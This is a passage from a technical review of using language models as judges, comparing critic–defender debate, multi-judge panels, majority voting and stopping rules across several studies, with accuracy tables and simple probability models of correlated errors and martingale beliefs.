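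Burleigh's criticism of the original comparison does not depend on that code, and the 2026 paper does not answer it or cite him. The paper's appendix still lists a baseline prompt with the faults he described. Under that prompt, the judge has to assess how well each answer deals with its "opponent's points", although a single judge sees no opponents. The main text describes a single judge that only picks the better answer, so the experiments may have used another prompt.

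Burleigh also proposed giving the single judge as many attempts as the debate has rounds and averaging its scores. This would show whether the gain comes from the arguments or from asking the model several times. The new version adds other comparison systems, but not this one.

### A critic and a defender for safety ratings

Advocates can also argue about the rating of a single answer. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, used this design to judge responses to jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model produce harmful content it would normally refuse. A critic argues that the response is unsafe, while a defender looks for a more innocent interpretation. Each proposes a level of risk, and a judge gives the final rating from 1 (safe) to 10 (completely unsafe).

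The procedure has four stages:

1. A model looks for clear refusals and rates these as safe without a debate.
2. It removes meaningless text from the remaining responses and chooses the five aspects of safety that matter most in each case.
3. The critic and the defender argue about those five aspects for up to three rounds. They stop early if they agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves.
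4. The judge reads the debate and gives a rating based on the same aspects.

The five shared aspects act as a rubric and are meant to keep small models on topic. They may also cause the debate to miss a harm that none of them covers.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 11,100 responses that people had rated for safety. They compared it with GPT-4o judging alone and with JailJudge, an earlier system that combines the opinions of several model judges. The table shows agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa. The last column shows the critic-defender system's cost as a share of GPT-4o's.

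| Model | JailJudge | Critic and defender | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.52 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 46% |

GPT-4o reached 0.76 on its own. The best small model came close for about $4 per 10,000 ratings, compared with $9 for GPT-4o, at mid-2025 prices. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this comparison does not include the strongest judges available now.

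This study gives better evidence than D3 that the arguments help, because Lin and colleagues tested the system without the debate while keeping the other stages. Kappa for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.73 to 0.57 without debate, and one round raised it to 0.70. The shared aspects mattered much less, since kappa was still 0.72 without them.

Debate also more than tripled the cost of each rating. Lin and colleagues did not test whether a simple vote among several judgements by Qwen3-14B would have done as well at the same cost. JailJudge's lower scores suggest that extra judges alone do not explain the gain, though JailJudge differs from the critic-defender system in other ways.

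The human labels may slightly favour GPT-4o. People reviewed a response a second time only when the first rater's score, GPT-4o's score and another model's score differed by more than two points. If the first rater and both models made the same mistake, nobody looked at the response again. The reviewers did not see the models' scores, but this only partly solves the problem.

### Questions on which people disagree

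Safety raters share a rubric, but on some questions people disagree even after careful thought, and a judge that always picks a winner may hide their disagreement. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collects about 900 such questions, each with two defensible answers, on subjects including moral dilemmas, politics, social norms and personal taste.

Radharapu and colleagues tested five models in several roles. A model could answer a question itself, with the option of calling it debatable. It could compare a short case for each side, or score each case separately. It could also judge a three-round debate between two copies of itself. They counted a response as neutral if the model called the question debatable, declared a tie or gave both sides the same score.

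The table shows the share of neutral responses on 100 political and social controversies from the website ProCon.

| Model | Answering | Comparing two cases | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

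A model that almost always calls these questions debatable will usually pick a side when it has to judge them. Prompt wording explains part of this contrast. When Radharapu and colleagues did not offer GPT-4o a neutral option, its rate of neutral answers fell from 94% to 78% on ProCon and from 85% to 31% on another set of controversial questions.

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate does not preserve neutrality. Neutrality was indeed lower after a debate than after answering in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. But a debate replaces a judge, so comparing two cases without a debate is the fairer baseline. In the published figures, ties were more common after a debate than under that baseline in 45 of the 50 combinations. Hearing each side reply to the other seems to have made these models less likely to pick a winner.

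A tie is not always the right verdict either. A judge may find one case better argued without agreeing with its position. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges paid more attention to reasoning and presentation than to the position defended. They also acknowledge that developers may want a model to take a side on a disputed question.

They report that judges kept to their initial stance whichever models were debating. Their evidence is that each judge declared ties about equally often with different debaters. But a judge could do that and still pick different winners, so this does not show that the arguments had no effect.

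Radharapu and colleagues had human votes on the moral, causal and linguistic questions to compare with the judges' verdicts. The more consistently a judge took one side, the less its verdicts resembled the divided human vote. Judges that scored each case separately matched that vote more closely than judges that compared the two cases.

### What advocates add when there is no right answer

An advocate can still point out mistakes that the judge can check. In the rug example, the bleach would damage the rug whatever the user's taste. An advocate can also mention something the judge has missed, such as that the user is in a hurry and needs short instructions. But no advocate can prove how much brevity should count against detail, so that part of the verdict depends on the judge's preferences or on how persuasive the advocates are.

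In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) deliberately measured persuasiveness. They ranked nine models by having them debate open questions before GPT-4, and the ranking came close to one based on people's votes. Three students who judged 50 of the debates each agreed with GPT-4 81.3% of the time. Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a weak judge may reward a debater for seeming factual rather than being factual, and that human judges can make the same mistake. High agreement between GPT-4 and human judges would not reveal a mistake they share.

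Agreement with raters is weaker evidence than accuracy against a known answer. If most raters do not know that bleach damages wool, they may prefer a longer answer that recommends it. A jury that accepts an advocate's warning about the bleach will disagree with them, so its measured agreement will fall even though its verdict is better. A judge that shares the raters' preference for long answers will appear more reliable.

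Agreement is also hard to interpret when raters are divided. Suppose that, for every pair of answers, 60% of people prefer one and 40% the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random person 60% of the time. It will agree with the majority verdict 100% of the time, even though 40% of people would reject each of its verdicts.

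## Panels of judges that read each other's verdicts

Judges on a panel are meant to correct one another's mistakes by reading one another's verdicts, as people can when several mark the same essay. Results from 2023 supported this idea, but in larger experiments in 2026, panels often did worse than a single judge.

### How ChatEval ran its panels

Chan and colleagues used one model for every judge on a panel, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, and varied only the role in the prompt. The roles included a member of the public, a news author and a critic. For programming questions, they also tried a panel of experts, including one in the role of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python.

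They tested three speaking patterns:

- **One by one.** The judges speak in a set order, and each sees everything said so far.
- **Simultaneous.** All the judges write at once and read one another's comments in the next round, so the order of speaking cannot matter.
- **Simultaneous with a summariser.** An extra model condenses each round, and the judges read its summary.

At their best, all three patterns reached about the same accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 60.0% and 62.5%. The judges did not have to agree, because a program combined their verdicts.

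The main test in the experiment that Chan and colleagues published in 2024 had 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Three people had compared each pair, and their majority verdict was the reference. The table shows how often each method matched that verdict, averaged over five runs. The panels had two judges and two rounds.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
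|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 53.7% | 60.8% |
| Judges with different roles, no discussion | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Judges with different roles, with discussion | 60.0% | 63.8% |

The three people matched the majority between 68.8% and 76.3% of the time, although that majority included their own votes.

When every GPT-3.5 judge had the same role, the panel scored 53.8% even with discussion, no better than a single judge. Giving the judges different roles added about two points without discussion and six with it.

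However, these differences depend on very few verdicts because there were only 80 questions. GPT-4's 2.3-point gain from discussion amounts to about two questions. The result was stable across five runs on these questions, but the gain may not appear on others.

In a second test, people had rated replies to 60 conversations on four qualities. Chan and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with these ratings using Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-4, the average correlation was 0.658 with a single judge, 0.664 with a panel that held no discussion and 0.684 with a panel that did. Most of the gain was in ratings of how natural the replies were. On groundedness, or how well a reply rests on the facts provided, the correlation fell from 0.774 with a single judge to 0.722 with discussion.

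*DEBATE* (2024) describes a similar panel in which one model must criticise the others' arguments. The panel outperformed earlier methods on the same conversations and on SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings.

### Why judges need to make different mistakes

Combining judges helps only if they do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of *K* judges is wrong with probability *e*, and count an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. The variance of one judge's result is *e*(1 − *e*), which measures how much it scatters around the average. If *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the share of judges who are wrong has variance

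*V* = (1/*K*) · *e*(1 − *e*) · [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*].

A single judge that is wrong 10% of the time has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For three such judges with unrelated errors, *r* = 0 and *V* = 0.09/3 = 0.03. If *r* = 0.8, then *V* = 0.03 × 2.6 = 0.078, only 13% lower than for one judge. Adding more judges would barely help, because *V* cannot fall below 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072.

Correlation raises the error rate of a majority vote as well as the variance. With unrelated errors, at least two of the three judges are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. In a simple case with *r* = 0.8, all three judges give the same verdict, right or wrong, 80% of the time and decide independently otherwise. The vote is then wrong in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.8% = 8.6% of cases, little better than a single judge's 10%.

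In the earlier wool rug example, three judges that do not know bleach damages wool will probably all prefer the longer answer. Voting cannot correct the mistake, and discussion can correct it only if one of the judges notices the problem.

Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, measured how similarly real model judges score replies in simulated debates. They used six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released by mid-2025. The average correlation was 0.844 between scores from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.772 between scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Across all six models, correlations ranged from roughly 0.65 to 0.91 on three of the four criteria.

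Judges that are all correct will agree, so a high correlation between scores does not prove that their errors are correlated. But the six models shared some clear mistakes. In one debate about whether the Earth is flat, the user said that it is not, and the system was supposed to oppose the user but argued for the same side. The official human verdict was that the reply failed all four criteria, while all six models passed it on all four.

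A panel needs judges that are both accurate and different from each other, and these two aims can conflict. Judges based on a small Llama model correlated only 0.17 to 0.27 with the larger models. Miyaguchi and Johnston found that adding these judges changed the combined rankings more than reweighting the six similar judges did, but they do not claim that the small judges were more accurate.

### Panels that mark answers right or wrong

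*SLMJury*, published in June 2026, tested 16 small language models as judges on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge read a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, was the most accurate, at 89.55% over 64,824 verdicts.

Voting barely improved on this. The most accurate of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges scored 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 percentage points. The standard error at this accuracy is about 0.12 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. *SLMJury* attributes the result to the judges making mostly the same mistakes, as the variance formula would predict.

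The debates had worse results. Each had three judges and followed the panel procedure described earlier. Some panels combined different models, and others used three copies of one model at different temperatures, which control how random the output is. The table compares each panel with its strongest member judging alone.

| Panel | Debate | Strongest member alone | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
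| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 84.52% | 87.81% | −3.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 83.89% | 85.96% | −2.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, three copies | 87.04% | 87.81% | −0.77 |
| Phi-4-mini, three copies | 86.92% | 87.61% | −0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three copies | 78.01% | 79.91% | −1.90 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three copies | 75.59% | 76.37% | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, three copies | 62.96% | 65.53% | −2.57 |

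One cause was that judges abandoned correct verdicts. In the debates between copies of Qwen3-4B, the debate ended immediately if all three judges agreed at the start. When they disagreed, the others persuaded a correct judge to switch with wrong arguments in 35 to 40% of cases. Any switches from wrong verdicts to correct ones were not enough to make the panel as good as a single judge.

Comparing a mixed panel with its strongest member is a demanding test, because using that judge alone would require knowing in advance which one is strongest. Members of the first panel in the table averaged 83.6% on their own and members of the second 82.5%, so both panels did about a point better than their average member. Part of the loss in the panels of copies may come from temperature, because two of the three copies ran with extra randomness.

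The experiment also does not show whether discussion is worse than voting, because the debating models had at most 4 billion parameters, while the voting panels used models of 8 to 14 billion. *SLMJury* does not compare a debate with a vote among the same three judges.

Its conclusion applies only to binary verdicts and one debate protocol. The suggested explanation is that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss. This is plausible, but the judges exchanged reasons as well as verdicts. The reference answer may matter as much, because a judge that already has the right answer has less to learn from another judge.

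### Strict and lenient judges

If binary verdicts are the problem, panels should do better at scoring essays, where judges can discuss strengths and weaknesses. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries. People had scored each text from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Six models served as judges, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5.

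The main panel had two copies of the same model. The strict judge was prompted to assume that the text had flaws and to give high scores only on clear evidence. The lenient judge was prompted to recognise strengths and give the benefit of the doubt. Each scored the text alone, then read the other's scores and reasons and revised its own over four more rounds. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

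Song and colleagues also tested each role alone, a panel of two neutral judges, and a panel in which the strict and lenient judges could read each other's reasons but not each other's scores. The table gives averages over the six models. The error is the square root of the average squared difference from the human score (root-mean-square error).

| Method | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error |
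|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | | 4.29 | |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.94 | 0.68 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.73 | 3.96 | 0.69 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.88 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.58 | 4.23 | 0.50 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 0.94 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 3.67 | 0.99 |

Discussion lowered the scores. The panel's mean was 2.90 for essays, below the midpoint of 3.15 between the strict and lenient judges' means, and 3.83 for summaries, below the midpoint of 3.95, so the strict judge had more influence than the lenient one.

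Song and colleagues show that this happened but do not establish why. Flaws may be easier to argue for than strengths. A strict judge can point to a particular spelling mistake, while a lenient judge can often make only the general claim that the essay is good enough. The prompts for later rounds may also have contributed, since they told the lenient judge to lower any high score it had given without evidence.

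Seeing the scores seems to have helped the judges coordinate. When the scores were hidden, the average error rose and the judges ended further apart. This counts against the possibility that the judges drifted towards whatever numbers they saw, because hiding the scores should then have helped.

Coordination did not make the judges accurate. The two copies of Qwen3.5-9B began a full point apart on the essays and almost agreed after one exchange, but on a score well below the human one. With Gemma3-27B, the panel's average essay score stayed between 3.50 and 3.57 throughout, close to the human mean.

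The panel also ranked essays less accurately. The correlation with human rankings was 0.504 for a single judge and fell to 0.424 when the strict and lenient judges discussed the essays. It was 0.499 for a strict judge alone, so strictness lowered the scores but hardly changed the order of the essays. Song and colleagues mainly blame the opposing roles, but the correlation was only 0.451 with two neutral judges, so about two thirds of the loss on essays occurred without those roles. On summaries, the correlation fell very little with neutral judges, and the opposing roles account for most of the drop from 0.458 to 0.409.

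The panel's error also depends on which model has which role. When Gemma3-27B was the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B the lenient one, the error on essays was 0.746. Swapping their roles raised it to 1.143. Both panels did worse than either model alone with a neutral prompt (0.528 and 0.640), even though they combined two different models.

Individual models differed from these averages. Two neutral copies of Qwen3.5-27B did better than one on both tasks, while two neutral copies of Gemma3-12B did much worse than one on essays, with an error of 1.035 compared with 0.643 for the single copy. The lenient judge ranked the texts less accurately than the single neutral judge, so its low error may partly reflect the high human scores in these datasets. On a set of poor essays, a strict judge might come closer to human scores.

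### When a minority should overrule the majority

A panel that discusses and then votes can still outvote the one judge who is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens and whether a program can detect it. Its panels answered questions instead of grading answers, so the results may not fully apply to judging.

Each panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models answered 1,754 questions independently and then debated for two rounds. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them (25.5%). The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect rule for choosing between the two sides in split votes would have raised this to 84.3%.

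He and colleagues trained a program to predict when the minority is right. It combines many small decision trees and uses 22 features of the debate, of three kinds:

- how the models behaved, such as who changed position, who added new arguments and how often each side's reasoning won agreement from others;
- how the votes changed;
- how GPT-4o rated the reasoning of each side.

The program overturns the majority only when the predicted probability passes a threshold. For comparison, GPT-4o read the whole transcript and chose a side itself.

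| Rule | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the transcript | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Trained program | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

Overturning the majority vote helps only when the minority is more likely to be right than not, because each wrong reversal cancels a correct one. GPT-4o found more of the correct minorities than the program did, but most of its 164 reversals were wrong.

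He and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o shares the blind spots of the models it judges. GPT-4o may also have intervened too often. The program learned from questions with known answers and used a threshold chosen to maximise its net gain, while GPT-4o had neither advantage. The minority was right in 42.7% of the cases GPT-4o reversed, compared with 25.5% overall, so GPT-4o did get useful information from the transcript. Requiring more confidence before a reversal might have turned the loss into a gain.

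The program's gain is also somewhat uncertain, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six question sets using the same predictions they report results on. They acknowledge that this risks overfitting. The best single threshold for all six sets gave a gain of 1.08 points.

The most useful features measured how much agreement each side received. A verdict was less trustworthy when the minority's arguments had won almost as much agreement as the majority's. The program worked best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were correct, probably because a minority can point to a specific error in a calculation. Its reversals were least reliable on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions. There the minority was right in 47% of split votes, but the program made only five reversals and two were wrong.

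A simpler method is to give more weight to confident judges, but how well confidence reflects good reasoning can depend on a model's role. When two models debated rubric-based scores in *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), confidence tracked the quality of reasoning about twice as closely for the model making the case as for the model checking it.

### How far the task and the baseline explain the results

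The table shows the effect of a panel debate in each grading study. Changes in accuracy and agreement are in percentage points. An increase in error means that the scores moved further from human scores.

| Study | Task | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Comparing open-ended answers | Single judge | +6.3 |
| Chan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Comparing open-ended answers | Same method without discussion | +4.5 |
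| Chan and colleagues, GPT-4 | Comparing open-ended answers | Single judge | +3.0 |
| Chan and colleagues, GPT-4 | Comparing open-ended answers | Same method without discussion | +2.3 |
| Song and colleagues, neutral judges | Scoring essays | Single judge | Error up 14% |
| Song and colleagues, neutral judges | Scoring summaries | Single judge | Error up 1% |
| Song and colleagues, strict and lenient judges | Scoring essays | Single judge | Error up 45% |
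| Song and colleagues, strict and lenient judges | Scoring summaries | Single judge | Error up 19% |
| *SLMJury* | Marking answers right or wrong | Strongest member | −0.7 to −3.3 |

*SLMJury* suggests that debate may help with open-ended work even though it harms binary verdicts. The essay results don't fit this explanation, because essay scoring is open-ended and the panels still did worse. The type of text cannot be the whole explanation either, because the summaries came from SummEval, one of the datasets on which *DEBATE* reported a gain.

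The form of the verdict explains more, because a judge comparing two answers can become stricter about both without changing which one wins. ChatEval's panels could therefore have drifted downward in the same way without affecting their main result. This cannot explain everything, since the panels of strict and lenient judges also ranked texts less accurately.

The roles differed too. A strict judge is instructed to score low, while a news author and a critic may notice different things but have no such instruction. The ChatEval results suggest that judges need somewhat different perspectives to benefit from discussion, and the essay results suggest that a built-in preference for low scores is the wrong kind of difference. No study has tested both kinds of role on the same texts.

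ChatEval's single judges also had more room to improve. They matched the human verdict in 54 to 61% of cases, while the best judges in *SLMJury* were right almost 90% of the time. But the two figures measure different things, and even the weakest judges in *SLMJury* did not gain from debate.

The choice of baseline makes the results harder to compare. Only Chan and colleagues directly compared discussion between judges with combining the verdicts of judges working independently, using models from 2023. For question answering, He and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Choi, Zhu and Li that found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers when the final answers were combined in the same way.

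Researchers could often make this comparison without running new debates. In *SLMJury*, every debate began with three independent verdicts, so a majority vote on those first verdicts would show whether the judges lost accuracy by talking to each other or whether the panel was weak from the start.

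## Number of rounds, order of speaking and when to stop

Each further round requires more model calls and lets the participants correct mistakes or make new ones. In a judged debate, the judge only reads the extra speeches, but in a panel debate the judges use the extra round to revise their own verdicts and can persuade one another to abandon correct ones.

### Rebuttals and further rounds in judged debate

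A debater needs a second speech to answer points it could not foresee when it gave its first. In the invented case of Marta's boat, the debater for A had no reason to mention the damaged hull until its opponent quoted the line about spring. A third round helps only if that reply needs an answer, so each extra round should matter on fewer questions.

Model judges gained little from rounds after the first in experiments by Khan and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues, though people may need more rounds. The best evidence that debaters' replies help judges comes from a study that trained debaters through self-play. On harder questions, judges who read these debates did better than judges who read two separate cases. But judges were equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates, so something other than the replies may explain the difference.

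When the judge or a program decides when to stop, hard questions produce longer debates, so the extra rounds look harmful even if they help. Comparing long debates with short ones can therefore mislead. A fairer test is to continue debates past the point where they would have ended. When Harrasse and colleagues did this with D3, only 6% of verdicts changed.

### Why an exchange of verdicts might not help a panel

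*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect no improvement, on average, when the members of a panel read one another's answers. In its model, each member holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. All members answer at the same time, then each reads the answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears.

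Suppose three identical members each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After reading three answers, each has a total weight of 8.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 |

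The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6, exactly where the members started. The same holds for other numbers. If *p* is the belief in the right answer, *s* the total weight and *n* the number of answers read, the weight on the right answer is *sp*, and reading adds *np* to it on average. The expected new belief is therefore

(*sp* + *np*) / (*s* + *n*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A debate may strengthen or weaken the belief in the right answer, but neither direction is favoured.

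The result holds only if the answers a member reads come from members whose average belief matches its own. Identical members who all read one another meet this condition, but members who read only their neighbours in a line or a ring may not. If the members differ, one member's belief can drift, but the group's belief still stays constant on average if everyone reads everyone and all start with the same total weight.

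Voting improves on a single member if the members err independently. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of five is right 68.3% of the time. In the example above, a vote taken after the exchange is right 64.2% of the time, slightly less often than a vote taken before it. By then the members have all read the same three answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

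All of this assumes that members count answers and ignore reasons, so a sound argument for the right answer and a poor argument for a wrong one each add 1 to the weight of the answer they support.

### Debate and voting with the same models

Choi and colleagues also compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. The table shows average accuracy when each copy read the answers of all the others. The copies first answered independently, and the vote used those answers. The rounds came afterwards.

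| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the gap between voting and a two-round debate comes from the arithmetic set, where voting solved 99% of the problems and debate solved 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still leads by 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

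Only one of the seven sets involves grading. The models had to choose the more helpful or less harmful of two texts, and every method agreed with the human choice between 44% and 54% of the time. These rates are so close to chance that we can learn little from the experiment about panels that evaluate answers.

The average member's accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds on most sets, as the theory predicts, but Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The published series seems to begin after the first exchange, since it starts at 54.0% on the arithmetic problems, while a Qwen model working alone solved 81.4% of them. The first exchange apparently lowered accuracy, which the theory does not predict.

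Some earlier reports of gains from debate may be due to how the final answers were extracted from the models' responses. When Choi and colleagues used an older program to extract answers to school mathematics problems, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. After they told the models to write the final answer in a fixed format, both scores rose, and voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%.

Debate and voting scored within 1.6 points of each other on four sets when run with three copies of GPT-4, a stronger but now old model. Choi and colleagues also tried making the Qwen debaters keep any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised the score of a five-round debate by about four points, to 75.2%, still below the plain vote.

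### A model in which reasons carry weight

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, claim to prove that debate beats a vote on the first verdicts. In their model, each judge works from some interpretation of the task, and one interpretation is right. A judge treats the responses of its peers as evidence about which one that is. If *θ* is an interpretation, *x* the task and *z*₁ to *zₙ* the responses, the judge's belief after reading them is

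P(*θ* | *x*, *z*₁, …, *zₙ*) ∝ P(*θ*) · P(*x* | *θ*) · P(*z*₁ | *θ*) · … · P(*zₙ* | *θ*).

Hu and colleagues make five main assumptions:

- A judge is more likely to reach the right verdict under the right interpretation than under any other.
- The task itself is more likely under the right interpretation.
- No judge rules out any interpretation in advance.
- Given the interpretation, the responses are independent of one another.
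- At least one of the first responses fits the right interpretation better than any other.

In the wool rug example, suppose two of three judges praise the detailed answer and the third warns that bleach damages wool. An undecided reader considers the warning eight times as likely from a judge who understands the task as from one who does not, and each piece of praise twice as likely from a judge who has misunderstood. The combined odds are 8 × ½ × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of the right interpretation, so the minority's reason outweighs two votes. In Choi and colleagues' model, the reader would have counted two answers against one.

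However, the theorem does not follow from the assumptions. If each piece of praise were four times as likely from a judge who has misunderstood, the odds would be 8 × ¼ × ¼, or 1 to 2, and the reader would favour the wrong interpretation even after reading a good argument.

The proof also treats a vote on the first verdicts as barely more accurate than the average judge. This is false for independent judges, and the error grows with the size of the panel. A vote among 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time, so debate could make every judge more accurate and still produce less accurate verdicts than that vote.

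The main disagreement is therefore over what judges learn from their peers. Discussion adds nothing on average if judges respond only to the number of votes, but it can help if good reasons move them more than bad ones. The independence assumption also becomes less realistic with each round, because judges who have read the same arguments will repeat them. A panel that treats these repetitions as new evidence becomes more certain without gaining information.

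### A statistical rule for stopping

Hu and colleagues gave seven copies of a judge up to ten rounds. A debate ends at once if all seven agree. To decide how many rounds to allow when they do not, Hu and colleagues use the following rule:

1. After each round, count how many of the seven judges are right on each question.
2. Fit a Beta-Binomial mixture to these counts. A Beta-Binomial distribution gives each question its own chance that a judge is right, and those chances follow a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Mixing two of them allows one peak for questions that most judges get wrong and another for questions that most get right.
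3. Compare the fitted curve with the previous round's. For every value between 0 and 1, find the share of questions whose chance of a right verdict lies below it, and take the largest difference between the two rounds. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. Stop when the largest difference has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

If *S* is the number of correct judges on a question, the mixture is

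*S* ~ *w* · BB(7, *α*₁, *β*₁) + (1 − *w*) · BB(7, *α*₂, *β*₂),

where *w* is the weight of the first distribution and each *α* and *β* sets the shape of one curve. Suppose the fitted curve puts 40% of questions below a chance of one half after round 3, and 37% after round 4. The difference at that point is 0.03. Round 4 counts as stable if the difference is below 0.05 everywhere else too.

The rule counts correct judges, so it can only be run on questions whose right answers are known. Anyone grading new work would have to run it on a labelled sample first and then apply the resulting number of rounds. It also sets one limit for the whole set of questions, so it can't be used to decide when to stop a particular debate. A stable curve doesn't mean that the judges are right, either. Hu and colleagues found that panels tended to end with all seven judges right or all seven wrong.

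The table gives their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model they tested. MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything include images.

| Questions | Vote | Three rounds | Stopping rule | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% (4 rounds) | 82.3% |
| JudgeBench | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.7% (6 rounds) | 68.1% |
| LLMBar | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.3% (5 rounds) | 81.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% (5 rounds) | 74.3% |
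| MLLM-Judge | 68.0% | 68.2% | 68.6% (5 rounds) | 69.3% |
| JudgeAnything | 83.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% (8 rounds) | 85.7% |

Compared with a limit of ten rounds, the rule used two to six fewer rounds and lost at most 0.6 points. But it always used more than three rounds, and it gained at most 0.6 points over stopping at three. A fixed limit of three would have given most of the benefit without curve fitting.

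Results for the other models are less favourable to debate. The ten-round debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, lost in six and tied in one, and the average gain across all 22 was only 0.3 points. Most of the differences are smaller than the published error margins. Llama 3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on BIG-Bench, where the task is to decide whether statements about sport are plausible.

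LLMBar is the exception, since all four models tested on it gained 1.0 to 4.1 points. In most LLMBar pairs, the worse answer has some superficial appeal, so a judge that identifies the flaw can point it out to the others. On this kind of task, the judges' reasons should matter more than how many of them vote for each answer.

Hu and colleagues also used Gemini to run a judged debate with assigned positions on five of the sets. The debate scored below the vote on all five, for example 60.7% against 66.1% on JudgeBench. They suspect that giving the wrong side an equal hearing helps it persuade the judge.

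### How quickly a panel stops disagreeing

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* gives more direct evidence of why judges change their verdicts. Seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 programs were correct, first independently and then over three rounds. In each round, each judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasons for each.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* reports that, on the 291 programs with usable verdicts throughout, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, 98.6% after two and 99.3% after three. Judges changed 11.8% of their verdicts in the first round, 0.7% in the second and 0.1% in the third. The accuracy of the majority verdict rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Stopping early therefore preserves little disagreement unless the panel stops before the first round.

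Most of the individual changes were probably improvements, because 96.3% of them went towards the majority that the judge had just seen, and that majority was usually right. The panel's verdict hardly changed because the majority had already outvoted the dissenters. But the debate removed dissent that could have warned of wrong verdicts. Before the debate, 16 of the panel's 24 wrong verdicts had at least one dissenter. After three rounds, it had 22 wrong verdicts, all unanimous.

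Three control conditions show how much of the agreement depended on the arguments. The table covers 280 programs with usable verdicts in every condition. The last column gives each condition's rise in unanimity as a share of the rise in the full debate.

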